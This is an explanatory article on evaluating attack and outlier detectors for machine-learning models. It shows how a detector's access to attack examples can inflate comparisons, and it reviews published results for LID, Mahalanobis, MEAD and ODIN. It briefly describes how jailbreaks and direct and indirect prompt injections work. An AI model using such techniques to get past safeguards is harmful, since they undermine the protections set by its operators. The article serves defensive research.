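# Method or training data: controlling for access to attack examples when comparing attack detectors

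## How access to attack examples can confound a comparison of detectors

People attack machine-learning models with inputs designed to make them fail, such as an image with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels, or a prompt worded to get a chatbot past its safety rules. One common defence is a detector, which scores how likely each input is to be an attack and flags those that score above a threshold. Papers usually argue for a new detector with a table in which it outperforms older ones.

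Such a table can mislead if the new detector was trained on examples of the same attacks that appear in the test, while the other detectors were trained only on ordinary inputs. The new detector may have scored higher because its method is better or because it was trained on those attacks, and the table doesn't show which. In the second case, an old method trained on the same examples might have done just as well.

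Attack data are examples labelled as attacks that developers use to train, tune or calibrate a detector, or that the detector stores for comparison. A method's data access is all the data it could learn from before the test, including data used only to choose a setting or threshold. A supervised detector trains on both benign and attack examples. A benign-only detector trains only on benign examples and flags inputs that differ from them.

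The labels researchers give detectors don't reliably show whether a detector had access to attack examples. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of image detectors, call detectors trained only on benign examples "unsupervised". Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, call them "semi-supervised", and note that other researchers use the same term for models trained on labelled anomalies. Readers have to check how developers built a detector to know what it had access to.

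### Scores, thresholds and two measures

The threshold often comes from benign data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the score of an input $x$ as $s(x;R)$, where $R$ stands for the examples that shape the score. They take a set $C$ of benign inputs and a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the share of benign inputs that the operator can afford to flag, and set the threshold at

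$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x;R) : x \in C\}\big),$$

which is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the benign inputs do not exceed. With a budget of 5% and 1,000 benign prompts, about 50 of the prompts end up above the threshold. The detector flags a new input when its score is higher than $\tau_\alpha$.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. Researchers use two measures to deal with this. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The second is the detection rate when the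 threshold is set to give a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks when few false alarms are allowed, as a small invented example shows. A detector scores ten benign prompts and four attacks. Nine of the benign prompts score below 0.5 and the tenth, an unusual one, scores 0.90. The attacks score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. There are 40 pairs of one attack and one benign prompt. The three lower attacks each outscore nine benign prompts and the highest outscores all ten, so the attack scores higher in 37 pairs and the AUROC is 0.925, whatever threshold the operator chooses. If the operator accepts one false alarm in ten benign prompts, the threshold can sit just under 0.5 and the detector catches every attack. If the operator accepts none, the threshold has to rise to 0.90 and the detector catches only one of the four attacks.

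The same thing happens with real detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues report a detector that had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of that family at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. An AUROC of 0.918 means that these attacks scored higher than about 92% of benign prompts on average, but an attack has to score higher than about 95% of them to be caught at that threshold. If a family's scores cluster just below the threshold, the detector misses almost all of its attacks.

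Even when a detector has a good detection rate at a low false-positive rate, its usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. With 100 benign inputs for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

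Detection rates are also comparable only between detectors with the same false-positive rate, whatever data the detectors used. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Aldahdooh and colleagues measured an average detection rate of 78.69% for a detector called MagNet and 99.84% for one called NIC. Both use only benign data, so access to attack examples doesn't explain the gap. But MagNet flagged 0.2% of clean images and NIC flagged 10.12%, so we can't tell from these results which detector better separates attacks from clean images.

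### The attacks

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In images, the modification is usually noise too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can compute this noise from its gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack in this literature, takes many small steps that increase the classifier's error while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original.

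A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around restrictions on a language model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with something dangerous. Some people write jailbreaks by hand, for example by ordering the model never to refuse. Others run a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when appended to a request.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction meant to override the trusted ones, while in an indirect injection, an attacker plants it in a web page, document or other source that the model reads while working for someone else.

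Attacks in the same family share an algorithm, a template or a trick, and a detector that catches one family may miss another. A held-out attack family is one that researchers exclude from all training and tuning and use only for testing.

### How attack data reaches a detector

A detector most obviously gains access to attack examples through its training data. According to *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), developers of supervised image detectors usually create the adversarial samples for both training and testing with a single algorithm and loss function. Aldahdooh and colleagues followed this practice for two of the supervised detectors in their comparison. For one attack at a time, they trained each detector on 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%, using that attack to generate the adversarial images in both parts. A high score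 on such a test shows that the detector can recognise an attack it was trained on.

Information about attacks can also enter through a detector's settings, where it is easier to miss. Most detectors have a few numbers that someone must choose, such as how many neighbours to compare an input with or how much of a network to examine, and the natural way to choose them is to test which values catch the most attacks. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, trained a benign-only detector on clean images. When they moved to a harder dataset with 100 classes of image, they expected different attacks to leave different traces, so they adapted the parameters to each attack. The training was still benign-only, but the parameters now depended on information about each attack.

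The choice of layer or features can also depend on attack examples. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a model's internal activations. It may work far better on some of a large model's dozens of layers than on others, so a developer who picks the layer that performs best on the test attacks has used those attacks to build the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues avoided this by choosing their probe's layer on its training examples alone. Some detectors mix benign-only and supervised parts. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes one by Lee and colleagues that measures, at each layer, how far an input's features lie from those typical of each class. A benign-only system could compute those distances, but the logistic regression that combines them trains on both benign and adversarial data, so attack examples affect how much each layer counts.

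Some detectors compare each new input with a reference set, which is a store of benign and harmful examples. The harmful examples are attack data, even though such a detector can appear to need no training and its developers may fit no classifier to attacks. How much the detector gains from this data depends on what the examples contain. Plainly worded harmful requests provide information about harmful intent but little about the disguises that jailbreaks use. Including those disguises in the store brings the detector close to supervised training.

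A threshold set from benign scores, as in the formula above, uses no attack data. A threshold chosen for the best balance of hits and false alarms on a collection of attacks does use it, and if that collection is the test set, the reported detection rate will overstate the detector's performance. AUROC avoids this problem because it involves no threshold, but access to attack data can still affect the comparison in the other ways.

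Finally, training and test data may come from the same source and share features that have nothing to do with attacks, even when no test item appears in training. A detector can then rely on a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in that data but is not the property the detector is meant to detect. Arp and colleagues showed this with Android malware. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets and trained classifiers on two established feature sets. When they repeated the experiment with malware from Google's store, the share of malware caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6% with one feature set and from 88.3% to 73.4% with the other. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifiers had partly learned which store an app came from. Prompt datasets can have the same problem whenever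 the attacks come from one collection and the benign prompts from another.

Developers often describe their work in too little detail for a reader to rule these routes out. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still urges researchers to read their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment. One pitfall is data snooping, which means training with information that would not normally be available in practice. Arp and colleagues found it at least partly present in 73% of the papers, but they could not always tell whether it had occurred because some authors did not explain how they had split their data or tuned their settings.

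### Levels of access

Together, the routes form a rough scale, from a detector built without any attack examples to one built using examples of the same attack used in the test.

| Level of access | What the method can use before the test | Typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Benign data only | Normal inputs, for the score, the settings and the threshold | A model of normal inputs, with a threshold at a quantile of benign scores |
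| Benign data and stand-ins | Also noise, synthetic anomalies or unrelated outliers | Training against artificial outliers |
| Attacks for choices only | Also attack examples that pick a setting, layer or threshold | A validation set that contains attacks |
| Other attack families | Labelled attacks, none from the family in the test | Training or a reference set, with a held-out attack family |
| Same family, other source | Labelled attacks of the tested family, from a separate collection | Training on one dataset and testing on another |
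| Same attack, same source | Labelled attacks made in the same way as the test items | A random split of a single dataset |

The order is clear at the ends but less certain in the middle. Tuning one parameter on the tested attack may help a detector more than training it on thousands of examples of a very different attack. A single scale can only approximate both how closely the attack data resemble the test attacks and how much of the detector they determine. The bottom row can legitimately serve as a supervised ceiling, the score of a detector given the true attack labels, which researchers report as an upper reference rather than as a competing method.

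### Splitting a reported gain

Write $S(\text{method}, \text{data})$ for the performance of a method with a given data access, measured by AUROC or by the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. A typical comparison sets a new method with attack data against an old one without. Adding and subtracting the old method's score with attack data splits the difference into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned} S(\text{new}, \text{attack data}) - S(\text{old}, \text{none}) = {} & [S(\text{old}, \text{attack data}) - S(\text{old}, \text{none})] \\ & + [S(\text{new}, \text{attack data}) - S(\text{old}, \text{attack data})]. \end{aligned}$$

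The first bracket is how much the attack data would improve the old method's score. The second is how much higher the new method scores than the old one when both have that data. Both brackets contain $S(\text{old}, \text{attack data})$, which the typical comparison leaves out. It is the score of a matched-data baseline, a simple or older method given exactly the same data as the new one.

Here is an invented example, with AUROC as the measure.

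| | No attack data | With attack data | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| New method | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Gain from method | 0.05 | 0.01 | |

The developers of the new method report 0.92 against 0.80, a gain of 0.12. By the formula, 0.11 of that comes from the data and 0.01 from the method. But one can also change the method first and add the data afterwards. Then the method contributes 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 and the data contribute 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. Both splits add up to 0.12, and neither is more correct. The new method adds 0.01 for someone who has attack data and 0.05 for someone who has none.

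The two answers differ because method and data interact, and the interaction is 0.92 − 0.85 − 0.91 + 0.80 = −0.04. It is negative because the two improvements partly overlap. The old method can learn from examples most of what the new method detects without attack data. A positive interaction would mean that the new method makes better use of attack data than the old one does, which is a merit, but a different one from detecting attacks without that data.

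The two published cells are not enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of access to attack data. If the old method would have stayed at 0.80 with attack data, then under the formula the whole 0.12 gain comes from the new method. If it would have reached 0.95, the new method is worse than the old one at equal access, even though the reported 0.12 gain is accurate.

Goibert and colleagues tested two detectors of adversarial images of house numbers, each with and without attack data for training. Their new detector examines the pattern of connections that an input activates in the network, while the older one, LID, examines how an input's neighbours fill the space around it. Trained on clean images alone, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.873 and LID 0.776. With attack data, the figures were 0.884 and 0.835. If they had published only the new detector's result with attack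 data and LID's without, the gain would have been 0.108. At equal access it is 0.049 with attack data and 0.097 without, so the interaction is −0.048, close to the one in the invented example. Each AUROC has an 80% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 either side, so the split is approximate, but the new detector scores higher in both conditions, and unequal access would only have exaggerated its lead.

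### The bias runs both ways

Access to attack data can also favour the old method. In the invented table, the new method trained only on benign data scores 0.85 and loses to the supervised old method at 0.91, although the new method scores higher than the old one within each column.

The confound can change direction again when the supervised method is tested on attacks it wasn't trained on. In the invented example, the old method scores 0.80 and the new one 0.85 when neither has attack data. If the old method is instead trained on one attack and tested on another, it might score only 0.72. The new method, still trained only on benign data, then wins by 0.13. It would have won by 0.05 at equal access, and the other 0.08 is due to training the old method on the wrong attack.

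Training on attack examples can make a detector worse at catching other kinds of attack. Ye and colleagues trained detectors with and without labelled examples of one kind of anomaly, then tested them on each kind separately. On recordings of radio-spectrum misuse, the labelled examples raised detection of that kind and a close relative from almost nothing to above 93%, but detection of two dissimilar kinds dropped by over 50%. The drop for dissimilar kinds was small when the labelled anomalies looked very different from normal data. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) suggests one way this harm can happen. A classifier whose only training anomalies were blue digits seemed to have learned to look for blue, and it failed to generalise to other colours.

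The comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues shows how much access to attack examples can vary even among supervised detectors. On handwritten digits, LID was trained afresh on each attack it faced, while NSS was trained only on PGD images. NSS caught every image altered by a simpler gradient attack related to PGD. Against JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, NSS caught 0.01% of altered images and LID caught 84.73%. That gap can't safely be attributed to the method, because LID had been trained on JSMA and NSS had not. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) trained three supervised detectors on a single version of PGD and tested them on a wide range of attacks. Most of them did about as well as benign-only detectors.

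A benign-only detector can therefore gain an advantage when the test includes many attacks that the supervised detectors were not trained on. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) reports an average detection rate of 95.70% for a benign-only image detector, the highest in a table that includes both types. It puts the lead at 25% over the supervised NSS and 14% over the benign-only NIC. NIC also trained without attacks, but the lead over NSS may partly depend on which attacks NSS was trained on. The new detector also raised more false alarms than most of the others, so some of either lead may come from a looser threshold.

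## Image detectors trained on the attack used to test them

Two detectors of adversarial images from 2018 became common baselines for later methods. One is based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the other on the Mahalanobis distance. Both compute features of an image using only clean data, then pass them to a classifier trained on adversarial images. Over the next four years, other researchers retrained the detectors on different attacks or on none, which helps show how much of their performance came from the features and how much from the attack data. These experiments are now old, so they are better evidence about how to compare detectors than about today's best image defences.

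### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The local dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of directions in which it extends around a point. If the points lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a small circle takes in about four times as many of them, and if they fill a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in about eight times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate this growth from the distances $r_1(x), \dots, r_k(x)$ between an input $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours, in order from nearest to farthest:

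$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\log\big(r_k(x)/r_1(x)\big) + \dots + \log\big(r_k(x)/r_k(x)\big)}.$$

If $k$ is 4, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The second estimate is higher because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so neighbours in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost equally far away.

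Ma and colleagues argue that clean images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Adversarial noise can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image slightly off that surface. There, the image's neighbours spread out in more directions, which raises its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

To build the detector, they make two altered copies of each image in a clean batch, one with an attack and one with random noise of the same size. They run all the images through the network they want to protect and compute the LID at each layer, taking each image's neighbours from the clean batch. This gives each image a list of numbers, one per layer. They then train a classifier on these lists, with the adversarial copies as one class and the clean and noisy images as the other. Without the noisy copies, the classifier could learn to flag any noise.

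### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the nearest class. From clean training images, they compute the mean activation $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$ of each class $c$ at layer $\ell$, and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ that describes how the activations vary around these means. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the activation of a new image, its score at that layer is

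$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big).$$

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class, so a very negative score marks a suspicious image. The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, and an image is 5 units from the class mean on both, the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds 0.25.

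Lee and colleagues then add a little noise to the image in the direction that raises its score, and measure the score again. In their experiments, this separated normal from abnormal images more clearly. The final score is a weighted sum over layers, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They choose the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by training a logistic regression on validation samples, which gives layers that don't help a weight near zero. When the detector is meant to catch attacks, these samples include adversarial images.

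The distance has stayed in use longer than this design. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes it as a standard score for adversarial examples and uses it to flag jailbreak prompts.

Lee and colleagues compared their detector with LID on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with both set to accept 95% of normal images. Their detector caught 95.8% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest noise that fools the image classifier, and LID caught 82.9%. Both methods pass layer-by-layer features to a trained classifier, so attack data alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Neither figure measures how well a detector would do against an attack missing from its training data.

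### Where the attack examples came from

Many of these tests used the same attack for training and testing. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, followed Lee and colleagues' procedure for creating the test set, with a noisy and an adversarial version of each test image. In their supervised experiments, they trained the final classifier on 10% of this set and tested it on the other 90%. Such a detector is trained on few attack images, but they are generated by the same algorithm, with the same settings, as the attack images used to test it.

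Feature squeezing and MagNet, two other common baselines, need no attack examples. Feature squeezing compares the network's predictions for an image and a simplified version of it, such as one with fewer colours. A clean image usually keeps its label when simplified, but adversarial noise may stop working, so a large difference between the predictions suggests an attack. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained only on clean images and tend to reconstruct adversarial ones badly, so MagNet flags images with a large reconstruction error. It also compares the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction.

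Testing LID and the Mahalanobis detector on a different attack, without retraining them, is one way to find out how much their performance depends on the attack examples they were trained on.

### Training on one attack and testing on others

The usual training attack in such experiments is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image by one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear near the current image and looks for a small change that moves the image into another class.

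Lee and colleagues reported that their Mahalanobis detector could be tuned on FGSM and still detect BIM, DeepFool and CW. Ma and colleagues suggested more cautiously that LID might also detect attacks it wasn't tuned on. Wójcik and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM and tested it on other attacks, using ResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With ResNet on SVHN, the detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on FGSM and 0.722 on DeepFool.

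Part of the drop may occur because DeepFool images are harder to detect. The same detector reached 0.957 on DeepFool when it was trained on DeepFool, so about 0.04 of the 0.27 drop remains even with the right training data. The other 0.24 or so comes from training on FGSM instead. With DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the detector's score also fell sharply, from 0.999 on FGSM to 0.834 on DeepFool. The training attack made no difference in that case, because the detector also scored 0.834 when trained on DeepFool.

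Wójcik and colleagues also tested their own detector, which trains an autoencoder on the clean activations at each of several layers and passes the compressed activations to a classifier. Their AUROCs, averaged over the six pairs of network and dataset, are as follows.

| Test attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the test attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | Autoencoders, trained on the test attack | Autoencoders, trained on FGSM |
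|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| CW | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.914 |
| DeepFool | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.894 | 0.792 |
| Average | 0.929 | 0.897 | 0.953 | 0.885 |

The claim by Lee and colleagues holds up well for BIM and CW, where training on FGSM lowers the Mahalanobis detector's performance by less than 0.02 on average. On DeepFool, performance drops by 0.07, mostly because of ResNet.

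The ranking of the two methods also changes. The autoencoder detector is ahead by 0.02 on average when both detectors train on the test attack, and behind by about 0.01 when both train on FGSM. It wins 14 of the 18 comparisons in the first case and 8 in the second. Both methods have the same data each time, so the better method depends on which attack data are available. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between doing very well on a known attack and generalising to others. This is plausible because the Mahalanobis classifier uses only one number per layer, while the autoencoder detector's classifier uses 64 and so has more room to fit the peculiarities of one attack.

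Wójcik and colleagues also ran their detector without attack data, using a classifier trained only on clean images. With ResNet on SVHN, this version scored higher than the FGSM-trained one on all three other attacks, including 0.894 against 0.757 on DeepFool. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.619 on DeepFool, against 0.830 for the FGSM-trained version. The FGSM-trained version scored higher in 12 of all 18 comparisons. The two versions also used different classifiers and features, so the attack data may not explain the whole difference.

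Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, tried changing the attack in both directions. Their detector, JTLA, is trained only on clean images. At each layer, it counts the classes of an image's nearest neighbours among clean images and tests whether those counts are unusual for the class the network predicted. An image the network labels a cat, but whose neighbours are mostly dogs, gets a high score.

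They first trained LID and the Mahalanobis detector on CW and tested all the detectors on PGD. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector and JTLA did best, so the change of attack didn't obviously hurt the Mahalanobis detector. On SVHN, JTLA beat all the others. When they trained on PGD and tested on CW instead, the Mahalanobis detector did poorly. But deep kNN, which uses no attack examples, also did poorly, so a poor score on this test isn't enough to show that the training attack caused it.

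LID did badly in both directions, but it had also done badly in nearly all the tests where the attack stayed the same, so its failure is little evidence about the effect of changing the attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, had already found LID ineffective on adversarial images made using a different network.

The tests with an unchanged attack are more informative about JTLA. In those tests, LID and the Mahalanobis detector had been trained on the same attack used to test them, and JTLA still outperformed them in almost all cases on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Access to attack data can't explain JTLA's lead, because only the other two detectors had any.

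A benign-only detector can still suit one attack better than another. In the experiment with PGD for training and CW for testing, the best detector on CIFAR-10 was Odds, a benign-only method that adds noise to an image and measures how the network's relative scores for the classes shift. CW works by skewing those same relative scores. Raghuram and colleagues think this match explains the result. If so, Odds did best because of its design and not because of any training examples.

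### MEAD and its stricter scoring rule

Granese and colleagues changed the attacks on a larger scale and also changed the scoring. Their framework, MEAD, covers five detectors on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Feature squeezing and MagNet trained only on clean images. The three supervised detectors were LID; NSS, which uses statistical regularities of natural images; and KD-BU, which combines the density of clean activations around an image with the network's uncertainty. All three trained on PGD images at a single setting that changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

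The test used eight attack algorithms, including FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and CW. Where an algorithm allowed it, Granese and colleagues also varied its objective, the quantity that the attack is designed to increase. The standard objective pushes an image into the region that the classifier assigns to another class. One of the three new objectives is based on Gini impurity and pushes the image towards the region where the classifier is least certain.

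They grouped the attacks by how each attack limits the noise and by the size of the noise, and discarded any altered image that failed to fool the classifier. A detector got credit for an image only if it caught every successful attack in the group on that image. The AUROCs, averaged over groups, were as follows.

| Detector | Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Clean and PGD | 0.907 | 0.718 |
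| LID | Clean and PGD | 0.854 | 0.640 |
| KD-BU | Clean and PGD | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| MagNet | Clean only | 0.934 | 0.646 |
| Feature squeezing | Clean only | 0.728 | 0.664 |

Granese and colleagues conclude that supervised and benign-only detectors perform comparably, apart from NSS, and that training on one attack therefore doesn't generalise well enough to others. The results fit this, but five detectors are a small sample for comparing two groups. The benign-only average is higher on both datasets, but excluding KD-BU, a supervised detector that performs close to guessing, makes the supervised average higher on both.

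The scoring rule is a bigger difficulty, because it lowers scores even if the attacks are no harder. Suppose a detector catches each of four versions of an attack on 90% of images. If its misses are independent, it catches all four versions on only 66% of images, but if it misses the same images each time, it still gets credit for 90%. Part of a low MEAD score may therefore reflect how a detector's misses are spread rather than its training data.

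The results for individual objectives allow a check of this. The clearest group is PGD with a limit on the total change to the image, because it contains only one algorithm and the training attack instead limited the change to each pixel. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 when it catches 95% of attacks, so lower is better.

| Detector | Standard objective alone | Hardest single objective | All four objectives together |
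|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 75.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| LID | 82.1% | 83.7% | 95.4% |
| KD-BU | 88.6% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| MagNet | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% |

The supervised detectors have no general advantage even in the first column, which doesn't use the stricter rule, so this part of the conclusion doesn't depend on the scoring. In that column, feature squeezing does far better than all three supervised detectors, and MagNet does worse than all three.

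The rule does affect the sizes of the gaps, and in this group it makes the supervised detectors look worse relative to the others. LID's false-positive rate is 12 points higher when it must catch all four versions than on its hardest single objective. The increase is about 3 points each for NSS and KD-BU, and zero for the benign-only detectors. Feature squeezing does much worse in the last column than in the first, but the Gini objective alone accounts for that difference.

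MEAD also doesn't compare the supervised detectors with the same detectors trained on the test attacks, so it doesn't show how much performance they lost. Granese and colleagues point out that NSS does best on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, as its training attack did. With the standard objective, its false-positive rate is 40.1% on those attacks, compared with 75.7% on the group above. But the rate for MagNet, which wasn't trained on any attacks, falls even more, from 93.5% to 44.6%. NSS may therefore do better partly because those attacks are easier to detect.

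A small experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of changing the attack. Granese and colleagues attacked a simple classifier of points on a plane, trained a detector on attacks made with one objective, and tested it on attacks made with another, using ordinary scoring. A detector trained on standard attacks was 71% accurate on those and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on standard attacks. Training on both gave 79.8% on Gini attacks, about 18 points above the mismatched detector, but 66.3% on standard attacks, a gain of only about 3 points. Both results were lower than when the detector was trained only on the type of attack being tested.

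### Rankings that stayed the same

LID and the Mahalanobis distance can also work without attack data if a classifier trained only on benign images makes the final decision. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) tested both this way and compared them with its own features, HEAD, which combine the directions in which clean images vary least with a measure of how sharply the network's error curves around an image. With no attacks in the training data, the best version of HEAD averaged 0.949 over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, ahead of 0.859 for Mahalanobis and 0.721 for LID. Training a classifier on adversarial images improved all three, but HEAD gained much less than the others. The paper reports the best results from a search over settings, so the choice of settings may have given every method some information about the attacks.

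The comparison by Goibert and colleagues on SVHN is better controlled, because they used the same type of classifier, a support vector machine, with and without attack data. Their method keeps the network connections whose weights grew least during training, then adds them one at a time, strongest first, and records in a persistence diagram when clusters of connected neurons appear and merge. The three detectors ranked in the same order with and without attack data. Goibert and colleagues' method scored highest, followed by LID and then the Mahalanobis detector, which scored 0.772 with attack data and 0.712 without.

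The persistence-diagram method scored higher without attack data than LID did with it (0.873 against 0.835), although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The difference between the older methods is less clear. LID scored about 0.06 higher than the Mahalanobis detector when both or neither had attack data, but only 0.004 higher when the Mahalanobis detector had it and LID did not.

These figures come from one network, one dataset and PGD at one strength. Goibert and colleagues found the same ranking in their wider supervised and benign-only experiments, with a near tie on CIFAR-10. They chose each method's settings by cross-validation but don't say whether the cross-validation data included attacks, so the benign-only condition may have included some attack information.

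Papers that give LID and the Mahalanobis detector equal access to attack examples still disagree about which is better. Lee et al. and Cheng et al. found the Mahalanobis detector better, while Goibert et al. found LID better. Goibert et al. ran the Mahalanobis detector without its added noise. They also note that Lee et al.'s code uses the stated PGD strength as the size of each step, which allows much larger and more detectable changes to the image. Either difference could have changed which detector did better.

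## Out-of-distribution detectors tuned on the outliers they are tested on

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to any image, even a street scene or random noise, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging such inputs, called outliers, which come from a different source than the classifier's training data. Unlike attacks, outliers are not designed to fool the classifier, but researchers compare outlier detectors in much the same way as attack detectors, and Lee and colleagues proposed their Mahalanobis detector for both tasks.

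Outlier detectors gain access to the test data mainly through their settings. Many run on an already trained classifier and have only a few settings, which researchers have often chosen using outliers from the same dataset they then used for testing.

### How ODIN works and where outliers enter

The simplest outlier detector, the softmax baseline, uses the classifier's own confidence. Given an image $x$, a classifier computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The baseline flags the image if its highest probability is below a threshold, which is the only thing to tune.

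Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, added two steps to this baseline and called the result ODIN. One step divides the raw scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, so that the confidence score becomes

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)/T)}.$$

A high temperature brings all the probabilities closer together, but it can also change which of two images scores higher. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets raw scores of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, while an outlier gets 5, 3 and 3. At $T=1$, the photograph scores 0.73 and the outlier 0.79, because the photograph's raw score for cat is close to its score for dog. At $T=1000$, the photograph scores 0.3346 and the outlier 0.3338, because the score now depends mostly on the average gap between the top class and the others, which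 is larger for the photograph. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for normal images than for outliers.

The other step changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big).$$

This is roughly the fast gradient sign method in reverse. It tends to raise the confidence score more for normal images than for outliers, because the score of a normal image usually changes more steeply with its pixels. ODIN then flags the image as an outlier if $S(\tilde{x};T)$ is below a threshold.

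Liang and colleagues used outliers to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. They considered ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$, or 210 combinations. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and picked the combination that missed the fewest of them when the threshold flagged 5% of normal images. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images from that dataset. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and the outliers were crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the softmax baseline missed 34.7% of outliers and ODIN missed 4.3%.

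The 210 combinations include $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, which make ODIN identical to the softmax baseline. ODIN therefore couldn't do worse than the baseline on the tuning images, and it was unlikely to do much worse on other images from the same dataset. The result shows how much ODIN helps when the outliers are known in advance, which may differ from how much it helps with unfamiliar ones.

### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector without outliers

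Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, ran both detectors without using outliers to choose any settings. For ODIN, they fixed the temperature $T$ at 1,000, since Liang and colleagues had found that the benefit of raising it levels off. They tested six values of $\varepsilon$ on held-out normal images and chose the one that raised those images' scores the most. For the Mahalanobis detector, they chose the added noise in the same way and weighted every layer equally. They then compared the AUROCs with those of the tuned versions. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and SVHN contains house numbers.

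| Normal images | Outliers | ODIN, tuned on outliers | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on outliers | Mahalanobis, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
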